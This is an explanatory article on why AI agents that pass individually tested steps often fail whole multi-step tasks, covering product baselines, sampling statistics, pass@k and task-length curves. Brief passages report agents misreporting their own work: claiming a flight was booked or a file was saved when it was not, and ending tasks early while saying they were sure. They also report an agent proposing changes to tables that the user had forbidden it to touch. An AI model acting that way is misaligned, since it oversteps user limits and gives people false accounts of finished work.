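# When AI models can do every step but fail the whole task

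## What it means to pass every step and fail the task

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies give agents jobs that take many actions, such as repairing software or compiling reports. Researchers who test agents keep finding that one can pass every part of a job when tested on each part separately, but still fail when it has to do the parts in a row. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, lists this among the patterns that recur across the field.

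### A monthly sales report

Suppose a company wants an agent to compile its sales report for October. Orders sit in one database, customer accounts in a second and refunds in a third. The job has six steps, and each builds on earlier ones:

1. Find the tables that hold orders, customers and refunds.
2. Extract October's orders, leaving out the cancelled ones.
3. Match each order to a customer account, to get its sales region.
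4. Subtract the refunds and total the sales for each region.
5. Compare the totals with September's and flag any region that moved by more than 10%.
6. Write a one-page summary with a chart and save it in the finance team's folder.

An evaluator first tests the six steps separately. For step 4, the agent gets a correct table of matched orders and only has to subtract and add up. It passes each of the six tests in 95 of 100 attempts. The evaluator then gives the agent the whole job, with only the request and access to the databases, and it delivers a correct report in 40 of 100 attempts. Some loss is expected, since six 95% chances multiply to about 74% (the product baseline), but 40% is far below that.

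In one failed run, the agent writes a query at step 2 that picks the right month but doesn't exclude cancelled orders. The query runs without an error. The agent then does steps 3 to 6 flawlessly on the wrong table, and the finance team receives a tidy report that overstates sales. In another run, all the totals are right, but by step 5 the agent no longer applies the 10% rule and flags every region whose total changed at all.

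Real tests show drops of this kind, though seldom so cleanly. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a robot simulator. The strongest agent succeeded in 52.7% of episodes that mainly tested remembering and deciding, 39.0% of those that mainly tested physical action, and 12.0% of those that needed both. The last rate is lower than the 20.6% given by multiplying the first two. But the combined tasks were new and longer, so some of the drop may come from their being harder. Many benchmarks report only the final result. On the 77 long command-line tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the best of 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, resolved 37, or 48.1%. A reader can't tell from that figure alone whether the model failed at hard steps or at chaining easy ones.

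### The terms

A step, or subtask, is a part of a task that an evaluator can set and score by itself. Whole-task success is the share of runs that meet every requirement of the full task. The human graders of *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance work built largely from the spreadsheets and emails of the energy company Enron, apply such a standard by failing the whole workflow for a single critical error, omission or unintended change. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, reports both partial credit, which is the average share of local goals that an agent completes, and the share of tasks whose full result meets the business's requirements. It notes that the first can be high while the second is low. Five correct steps out of six would give the sales agent 83% on the first measure and zero on the second.

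A language model only produces text. To use a database, it writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, and ordinary software runs the request and returns the result. One step can take several tool calls. Extracting October's orders might take three (list the tables, look at the columns, run the query), or ten if the first queries fail. When *Finch* ran 20 of its workflows through an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the median workflow took 16 tool calls and the longest took 107.

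The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. It holds the user's request, the standing instructions, and the record of the agent's calls and their results so far. By step 6 of the sales report, many pages of query output may follow the original request. On a much longer job, the record can become too long for the window, so some of the text has to be left out.

What stays in the record depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and control loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always means testing the model and the harness together. If the harness cut the line about cancelled orders from the record, the model could not have followed it.

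### Knowing, planning and executing

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates three things that a long task requires. Knowledge is information about the types of step and how to combine them. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution is carrying out the planned steps.

In the sales report, an agent has the knowledge for step 4 if it can subtract refunds from sales when told to. It plans well if it works out on its own that it must subtract the refunds before comparing October with September. It executes well if it then does all this correctly on this month's data, when the plan calls for it. A test of step 4 alone covers the knowledge and a single piece of execution, but almost none of the planning, because the evaluator did that by picking the step.

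Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether execution can fail on its own. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, so it didn't need to plan or supply any knowledge of its own. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in its total in more than half of its runs.

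Those were 2025 models that answered without writing out any reasoning first. Even then, models that reasoned first went much further. For example, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn. The limit of 15 turns is therefore out of date, but the experiment still shows that a model can know how to do a step, have the plan, and fail anyway.

Agents working with real data make mistakes in both planning and execution. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested agents on questions that required data from several databases, much as the sales report does. The best agent answered 57% correctly on the first attempt. Wrong plans and wrong implementations accounted for 90% of the failures, and few came from choosing the wrong data.

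### Why chaining changes the problem

When steps are tested separately, the evaluator supplies correct input for each one, but in the whole task each step starts from whatever the agent produced earlier. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes on data pipelines written by agents. The first score comes from running each component on correct input tables. The second is calculated in pipeline order and gives a component no credit if anything it depends on is wrong. GPT-5 scored 61.98 on the first and 30.79 on the second, so about half the credit it earned on the first score came from components that depended on faulty work.

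*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case almost identical to the sales agent's missing condition. An early table omits the filter for deleted records, and every later analysis reuses that table. If each step were tested separately, the model would lose one mark for this mistake, but in a chain the mistake becomes part of the data that later steps use, and none of those steps looks wrong.

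A chain also includes handovers, which belong to no single step. In *DSABench*, Luo, Wu and Xu (2026) give the example of a request about the song that shares its title with a certain film. One database identifies the film and another holds the songs. An agent can find both databases and write a valid query for each, but still fail if it does not pass the title from the first query to the second. Across 815 tasks in one fixed set-up, an agent using Claude Opus 5 found exactly the right databases for about 483. For 282 it also correctly described how they fitted together, and for 94 it got every query right as well. The agents were far from perfect on the individual queries too, and Luo and colleagues warn that unclear wording in some tasks may explain part of the failure.

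The agent must also decide what to do next, whereas when a step is tested separately, the first line of the test states what to do. In the whole job, the agent has to keep its own record of the requirements, the actions already done, the files produced and the facts discovered, which *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) calls the task state. Agents often fail to keep track of it. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user forbids any change to the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables, although the instruction is still in its context window.

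Finally, the agent has to judge when it has finished. When a step is tested separately, the evaluator ends the test by collecting the answer. In the whole job, the agent decides when to stop, and it may stop too soon or because of a false belief. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by reporting that the flight is booked, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The sales agent can likewise report that it has saved the file when the finance team's folder is empty.

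The published case most similar to the sales report comes from neuroscience. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the analysis of fruit-fly videos into seven stages, from tracking the flies to a final statistical comparison. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 passed the final stage when given it as a separate task with correct inputs, but no agent passed it in any trial of the full pipeline.

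The researchers then took the code from those full runs and gave its last stage correct results from all the earlier ones. The Claude Code agent's version now passed in two of three trials and the Codex agent's in one of three, so bad inputs explain much of the failure, but not all of it. Three earlier stages also came out worse in the full job than as separate tasks, even though their scores did not depend on upstream results. The agents also hadn't mastered every step to begin with. No agent ever passed the fly-tracking stage, even by itself, and only one of the four combinations of model and harness ever passed the stage that divides the flies' leg movements into phases.

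### Five proposed causes

Researchers have offered five main explanations for the gap, and more than one can be at work in the same run:

- Compounding error is the fall in whole-task success that comes from many small chances of failure in a row: in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), typical pass rates of 88% and 74% per segment became 47% and 16% over six segments.
- Context limits set in as tool inputs and outputs pile up in the window, since, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) notes, models reason less well over longer text.
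- Lack of effort means that the model applies less of its ability to the long job than to the short test, which is how Horstmann and colleagues read the simpler solutions that their agents produced in the full pipeline.
- Poor self-orchestration means that the agent plans, orders, tracks or checks the steps badly, although it can do each of them.
- Skills never trained together may fail to combine, because, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues mathematically, even perfect accuracy on single skills does not by itself rule out failure on tasks that chain them.

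### Why the cause matters

Each explanation suggests a different way for the finance team to get a correct report. If small errors are compounding, a check after each step might catch them. If the context window is the problem, the team could split the job into separate sessions that pass on only the finished tables. Firmer instructions might help if the model isn't putting in enough effort, and a written plan and a checklist might help if it orchestrates its own work poorly. If the model never learned to combine the skills, these remedies may not help much, and the team may do better to keep a person in charge of the sequence and give the agent one step at a time. A wrong guess about the cause costs money and leaves the team with reports that look correct but are wrong more often than right.

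An evaluator has a harder question to answer, because a developer or regulator may want to know what the model could do, and the test shows only what it did. If a better harness would lift the sales agent from 40% to 74%, the 40% describes the evaluator's set-up as much as the model, and anyone who treats it as a ceiling will underestimate what the model can do once somebody builds that harness. But if no harness, instruction or extra time moves the figure, the six scores of 95% are misleading, and a buyer who relied on them would be paying for an ability the model does not have.

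## Checking that the gap is real

An agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps 98% of the time will fail about a third of its full runs, even if chaining the steps makes none of them harder. Before looking for another cause, an evaluator has to calculate the failure rate that the step results predict and compare it with the agent's actual failure rate on the whole task.

### The procedure

1. List the steps that the whole task requires, and decide what counts as a pass for each.
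2. Test each step alone, many times, with correct inputs and with the same model, harness and settings that will run the whole task.
3. Multiply the steps' success rates together to get the product baseline.
4. Run the whole task many times and record the share of runs that meet every requirement.
5. Compare the two figures. If whole-task success is below the baseline by more than chance can account for, the difference is the unexplained shortfall.

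With 20 steps at 98% each, the baseline is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. Suppose the evaluator ran each step 100 times and the whole task 100 times. Measurement error could then explain a whole-task success rate of 60%, because the baseline and the measured rate each have a margin of error of eight to ten points. A true rate of 97.5% per step, which is too close to 98% to distinguish with that many trials, would predict 60%. Measurement error couldn't explain a whole-task rate of 20%. The steps would need a typical success rate of about 92%, which 40 failures in 2,000 step trials rule out. Either the steps get harder inside the whole task, or the whole task requires something that the step tests missed.

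The gap in the sales report is real by this standard. The 74% baseline has a margin of error of about eight points, and the measured 40% has a margin of about ten, so chance can't account for the gap.

The calculation works only if the whole task consists of the steps the evaluator tested. The robot benchmark by Huang and colleagues doesn't meet that condition, so multiplying its two simpler rates gives only a rough baseline.

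### How many clean trials a step needs

The claim that an agent can do every step is often based on only a few trials. Horstmann and colleagues gave each agent three trials per stage of their fly-video analysis. An agent with a true success rate of only 37% would pass all three about 5% of the time, so three passes are weak evidence that an agent can do a stage reliably. But in 73% of the agent-task pairs, all three trials had the same outcome, which suggests that most of the true rates were close to zero or 100%.

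Even if a model passes a step thirty times out of thirty, its true success rate on that step could be as low as about 90%. This follows the usual convention of ruling out only those rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps at 90% would give a whole-task success rate of about 12%. The table shows how quickly the number of trials needed grows.

| True success rate per step | Whole-task success over 20 steps | Trials without a failure needed to rule out a lower rate (rounded) |
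|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 30 |
| 95% | 36% | 60 |
| 98% | 67% | 150 |
| 99% | 82% | 300 |
| 99.47% | 90% | 570 |

So an evaluator who wants to show 90% whole-task success, and who judges each step on its own record, needs roughly 570 clean trials per step, or more than 11,000 in all. Judging the steps together takes far fewer trials. If all 20 steps get 29 trials each and none of the 580 trials fails, the combined record supports the same 90%, because a chain with a lower whole-task success rate would rarely produce so clean a record. A single failure on any step raises the requirement to about 45 trials per step. This method works only if every step is tested. Thirty clean trials of one typical step, with the other 19 assumed to be as good, still cannot rule out the 12% whole-task success rate.

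It also matters what the trials vary. The sales agent could total October's figures correctly 100 times and still fail on a month with an unusual refund. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of variation. If an evaluator runs M tasks N times each, and p is the agent's true success rate on a given task, the variance of the average score is

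(variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from chance variation between runs of a task. Adding new tasks also reduces the error from differences between tasks. For example, an agent might succeed 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With 500 runs, testing 25 tasks 20 times each gives a margin of error of about 11 points, while testing 100 tasks five times each gives about six.

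### One success in several tries

Some published scores count a task as solved if an agent succeeds in any of k tries, a measure called pass@k. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a model can ever do something, or who has a reliable way to pick out the correct attempt. It is much less useful for predicting how the agent will do with only one try.

Suppose an agent has a pass@10 of 50% on some step. If the tries are independent, its chance of success on a single try is only about 7%, since the chance of ten failures in a row at 93% each is about one half. Using 50% in the product baseline would therefore overstate the step's success rate by a factor of about seven. The baseline should use pass@1, the average success rate of a single try.

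The opposite measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all k tries succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@10 of practically 100% and a pass^10 of 35%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate both. If c of m runs on a task succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. Suppose seven of ten runs succeeded and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. One of them contains only failures, so pass@3 is 99%. Thirty-five contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29%.

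The two measures can rank the same models very differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7% on a single try. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on a single try and solved 47.5% all 20 times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores for succeeding at least once in three tries are two to three times as high as scores for succeeding in all three.

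The result for Claude Opus 5 also shows why it isn't safe to convert a benchmark's average from one measure to another. If the model had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would solve a given task 20 times in a row about once in 3,500 attempts. It did so on nearly half of the tasks, so it must be almost certain to solve many of them and solve the rest only sometimes or never. Similarly, a benchmark-wide pass@10 of 50% could mean a 7% chance per try on every task, or certain success on half the tasks and none on the others. The step tests should therefore report the success rate and number of tries for each step, not only an average.

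### When agents beat the baseline

The product baseline assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which can be badly wrong. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built simulated online services and gave 19 models tasks such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models attempted single steps and chains of up to 20 steps in the same services, five times each. For chains of two steps, the baseline and the measured success rate were almost identical, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the baseline was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time.

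Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the grading is lenient, because a chain's score depends only on the final result and the earlier steps that result needs. Successful runs on 20-step chains made a median of 14 tool calls, so agents were reaching the goal without performing every step. Second, a model that completes the early steps in a given service tends to complete the later ones too.

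This second effect can be large. In the population that Milletarì and Kundu describe, the agent's average success rate is 35%, so multiplying predicts 12% for two successes in a row. But if both attempts are on the same task, the true figure is 19%, because the easy tasks supply most of the double successes. An evaluator can remove part of this error by multiplying the step rates within each case (one month's sales data, for example) and then averaging the products. Wan and colleagues did this for each model and each service, and the 33-point difference remained.

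Failures also clustered. Excluding the chains that no model passed, there were 219 failed runs of 20 steps. In 169 of them, the agent put the simulated service into the correct state and failed only on its final answer. Two services accounted for 167 of those 169. A fixed error rate per step would have spread the failures far more evenly.

Agents can also beat the baseline by correcting their own mistakes, because a full run gives them feedback that a step test may not. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested coding agents on scientific imaging problems, first on the plan and the separate functions, then on the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight of the 22 whole tasks for which its plan was correct but its functions had failed their tests. It used the error messages and poor images from the full run to work out what to fix. It also solved three of the 22 tasks for which both the plan and the functions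 had failed.

A measured success rate far below the baseline is therefore strong evidence of a gap, but a rate equal to the baseline doesn't rule one out. If the steps tend to succeed together, the agent should do better than the product of the per-step success rates, so merely matching that product may mean that chaining the steps lowered its success.

### Clean starts and inherited ones

In a chain, a step can pass its own test and still leave the next step in a bad starting state. For example, a robot fetching a can may drive to a spot where its cameras can see the can but its arm can't reach it. The robot has succeeded at "move to the can", but "pick up the can" now fails.

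In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in a household simulator. For each group of skills, they trained a separate model to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. An agent chose which skill to call next and checked the result through the cameras. To test a skill alone, they restored the simulator to the moment when a human demonstrator had begun that skill. The robot then picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials, put them into containers in 11 of 13, opened doors in 7 of 7, and moved to its target in 27 of 35.

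The same models then attempted ten household jobs from beginning to end, three times each. The reference plans had four to 26 steps. On average the robot completed 19.5% of a plan, and in the round the researchers analysed closely, it finished one of the ten jobs, turning on a radio.

Compared with the product baseline, how early the runs broke down is stronger evidence of a gap than how few jobs the robot finished. The skills tested alone succeeded in 90 of 104 trials, or 87%. Multiplying that rate across the steps of each job, we would expect the robot to finish only about two of the ten jobs, so finishing one does not show a gap. But at the same rate, a robot that stopped for good at its first failure would still complete about 45% of the average plan. The real robot completed less than half of that, even though it could retry and change its plan.

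Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts by cause. In 58, the robot reached the object but failed to grasp, press or place it properly. In 37, it couldn't find the target or went for the wrong one. In the other 35, it stopped too far away for the next skill to begin. When the researchers loosened the check after each movement, so that the robot only had to reach the right area instead of coming within arm's length of the target, it finished none of the ten jobs.

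These numbers are limited because the samples for some skills are very small and a vision model assigned the causes. Also, people reviewed the results of the single-skill tests, whereas the simulator decided whether a whole job had succeeded, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the test suggests that any evaluator could save the state the agent has reached before each step of its full runs, and test the step from there as well as from a clean start. If the sales agent totals a correct table 95% of the time but its own matched table only 70% of the time, the evaluator knows to look at what differs between the two tables. An error in the table can make the total wrong even when the agent adds correctly, so the grader has to judge the step by what the agent could have done with the input it had.

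### What the step list leaves out

Multiplying the success rates of the steps accounts only for the steps on the list. If the finished job has to meet a requirement that nobody listed, the agent can pass every step test and still fail the job, and the failure will look like trouble with chaining the steps.

In an early example from software, METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared two ways of scoring the same work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that the projects could not add any of them to their code without changes.

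Four of those 15 submissions passed all the developers' tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had saved some work without finishing the job.

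METR notes that both projects have unusually strict standards and that its agent was basic. The model is also long out of date. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) reported a larger comparison, using agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests. METR does not call this a fundamental limit on what the agents could do, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

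The opposite mismatch occurs when the grader checks something that the instructions never mention. No model ever succeeded on 18 of the 226 chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, and for each of these the grader checks intermediate steps that the shortened instruction leaves out. A prepared solution passes, so the tasks are possible, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions or the models are to blame. Including these chains lowers success at 20 steps from 74.4% to 60.9%, a drop that an evaluator who hadn't examined them would have counted as a weakness of the models.

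To guard against both problems, the evaluator can check that every requirement in the final grading belongs to a step on the list and appears in the agent's instructions. A requirement that no step covers needs its own test before the multiplication is very informative.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Whole-task success counts a near miss as a failure, which magnifies small differences between agents. Over 20 steps, an agent that succeeds at 97% of steps finishes 54% of its runs, and one that succeeds at 99% finishes 82%. Li and colleagues score each business task by multiplying a series of checks, each worth one or zero, so a single wrong record makes the whole score zero.

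Some large gaps between step and task success shrink once you account for the chance of failure at each step. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of tasks. Six subtasks at 89.7% each multiply to 52%, so if a typical task has about six, this would explain the whole gap. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) cites results for older agents, which completed up to about 70% of the steps in research projects, though none completed more than 3% of the projects in full. It describes a typical project as eight kinds of work, from collecting data to writing the report. Eight steps at 70% each would give 6%, and ten would give 3%.

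In both cases the step figures come from full runs, not from separate tests with correct inputs. They are partial credit, so they already include any harm that chaining does to the steps. Comparing them with whole-task success shows how strict the scoring is, but not how much the agent loses by having to do the steps in a row.

Strict scoring can still be the right choice. A sales report with the wrong total for one region is no use to the finance team, even if the other five steps were done well. But a report saved in the wrong folder takes only a minute to fix. Publishing both measures lets readers judge which kind of failure occurred.

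### SkillHorizon

*SkillHorizon* measures how partial credit and whole-task success change as tasks of the same kind get larger. It simulates seven business settings: finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing. Each setting has a library of skills, which are written procedures, some with ready-made scripts. A generator turns the skills into concrete pieces of work and links them. One piece may need another's output, several may compete for the same crew or budget, and a later change may invalidate finished work.

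A rule-based program then completes every task using the same kinds of operations as the agents, which proves that each task is possible. A task's size is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) in the program's tool calls and their results. The 1,050 tasks fall into five size bands of 210, the smallest up to 64K tokens (about 65,000) and the largest up to 1M (about a million). In the documentation setting, tasks in the smallest band involve six to ten linked pages, and tasks in the largest involve 52 to 105.

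Five models attempted every task in the same harness. None of them was among the strongest models of late 2026, and three were lighter "Flash" versions. They could make more tool calls than the rule-following program had needed, which left room for mistakes. Averaged over the five models, the share of local goals met fell from 90.4% in the smallest tasks to 46.8% in the largest, and whole-task success fell from 76% to 22%.

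| Model | Local goals met, 64K | Local goals met, 1M | Task success, 64K | Task success, 1M | Task success, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% | 18.6% |

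The averages hide large differences between settings. Grok 4.6 completed every documentation task at every size, but no model completed any of the largest research or manufacturing tasks.

Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, 92.1% succeeded in full at the smallest size and 65.7% at the largest. Part of this drop comes from the 80% cutoff, rather than from good local work leading to a finished job less often as jobs grow. A small research task has three rounds of review, so an agent that misses one has met only 67% of its goals, and the run is excluded. The largest research tasks have five or six rounds, so an agent that misses one has still met at least 80%, and the run is included as a failure.

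Only 11 of the 5,250 runs met every local goal and still failed the task. The number is low partly because some local goals already require the result to fit in with other work. Still, when a run with high partial credit failed, some of the parts were nearly always missing or wrong.

In one analysis, agents in the social media setting ran a supplied script without error and submitted exactly what it returned, but the submission was sometimes rejected. The rejection rate averaged 3.4% in the smallest tasks and 16.5% in the largest. Most of the rejected submissions lacked a required reference to earlier posts or used outdated audience figures. The script had calculated correctly, but the agent had chosen its inputs badly. A test that checked only whether the script ran would have passed every rejected submission. But in the manufacturing setting, only one of 1,495 comparable submissions failed.

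Agents also recovered from mistakes less often in larger tasks. After a first failed attempt at a local goal, they succeeded within seven further checks 87.9% of the time in the smallest tasks and 73.0% in the largest. Their first attempt at an operation also passed less often when the harness had replaced the earlier outputs they needed with a summary (77.2%) than when those outputs were still in the context window (84.5%).

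Many agents stopped well before they ran out of tool calls. *SkillHorizon* looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. The share of these agents that had met less than a quarter of the local goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left rose from 2.4% in the smallest tasks to 54.0% in the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one documentation task after completing 11 of 81 pages, with 90% of its allowance unused, and said it was sure when asked. Possible reasons for such stops are covered later, under lack of effort.

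*SkillHorizon* never tests the steps alone, so it can't supply a true product baseline, but its small tasks allow a rough substitute. A task in the largest band involves at least eight times as much reference work as one in the smallest, so we can treat it as eight small tasks in a row. We raise the small-task success rate in each setting to the eighth power, then average over the seven settings. For Grok 4.6 this predicts 63% success in the largest band, or 51% if the ratio is sixteen. It achieved 52.4%, so multiplication may account for its whole decline. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the predictions are 37% and 24%, and it achieved 8.1%. Gemini also stopped early most often. In the largest band, 83% of its failed final answers came with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the allowance left. The predictions are loose because there are only 30 tasks per setting and size, but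 they suggest that Gemini's success rate fell further than multiplication can explain, while Grok's may not have.

A further experiment shows how much results can depend on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest of the five models overall, completed 9 of 50 finance tasks in the standard harness and 42 in OpenAI's Codex, with the same tasks and the same limits on tool calls. Changing the harness also changed the tool interface, the route to the model and the handling of long records, so nobody can say which of these mattered. An evaluator who tested the steps in Codex and the whole tasks in the standard harness would have found a large gap, most of it caused by the difference in harness.

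## Compounding error

Compounding error is the only one of the five causes that doesn't require the agent to work differently on a long task. A longer task gives the agent more chances to fail, which may be all that happened to Grok 4.6 on the larger *SkillHorizon* tasks.

### From step accuracy to task length

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. To find the longest task that the agent can finish at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and solve for n:

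n = ln(s) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time, since ln(0.5) is −0.693 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005. An agent that gets 99.9% right can finish about 693 steps half the time.

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% whole-task success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
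| 95% | 14 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth. This makes the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time about ten times longer. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so that length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Sinha and colleagues used the same formula to argue that slow-looking progress on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

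Like the product baseline, the formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. It also assumes that the model never recovers from a failed step. The estimate can be far off when these assumptions don't hold. For the 20-step chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, the baseline implies a 50% point of about 16 steps, but the measured success rate implies about 47.

"No recovery" means that any mistake ruins the run. An agent that finds and repairs some of its mistakes can complete longer tasks, because only the unrepaired mistakes ruin the run. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs half of its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a 138-step task. If it repairs nine in ten, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, as would an agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

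### Three curves for longer tasks

Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate roughly fitted METR's early results on 170 tasks. This means that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing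 both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant hazard rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But the people who tried METR's tasks did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, yet their success rate there was still above 20%.

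Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard rate changes with length. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. With k at 0.6, it falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles. The human value also fits well, predicting 22% success at 12 hours.

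Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead assumes that the hardest step alone decides the outcome, and that a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one. The model gives the task a number of random draws proportional to its length, and gives the agent a number that represents its ability. The agent succeeds if it has the highest draw. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of the draws. On a task at its 50% horizon, the agent has as many draws as the task. On a task twice as long, it has a third of the draws and succeeds a third of the time.

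The table compares the three curves. In the formulas, t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon.

| Curve | Chance of success | At twice the 50% horizon | At four times | 99% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 0.5^(t/h) | 25% | 6% | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.5^((t/h)^0.6) | 35% | 20% | 37 seconds |
| Hardest step | 1/(1 + t/h) | 33% | 20% | 7 minutes |

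For tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the Weibull and hardest-step curves are almost the same. METR's curve has the same form as Hilton's, except that METR estimates its steepness from the data. Hilton's reasoning implies a steepness of about 1, or a little less if human times are a noisy measure of length. METR's estimates for 14 older AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. At the 50% point, a constant hazard rate would give a steepness of about 1.4, and a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 would give about 0.8. The estimates are therefore evidence against a constant hazard rate, but they can't distinguish the Weibull curve from the hardest-step curve.

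At 99% reliability the choice of curve matters far more. Ord reports that, of the curves Hamilton compared, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 should therefore test it directly on the job, since extrapolating from its 50% horizon could give seconds or minutes, depending on the curve.

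The constant-hazard and hardest-step curves also assume different causes of failure. With a constant hazard rate, the agent fails by chance, so another attempt may succeed. If the outcome depends on the hardest step and that step is beyond the agent's ability, the agent will probably fail again. Hilton notes that both are simplifications. Agents can recover from small errors, and they sometimes fail on steps that are not the hardest. Ord suggested combining the two in a model where the agent must pass a series of steps of varying difficulty.

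### Mixing easy and hard tasks

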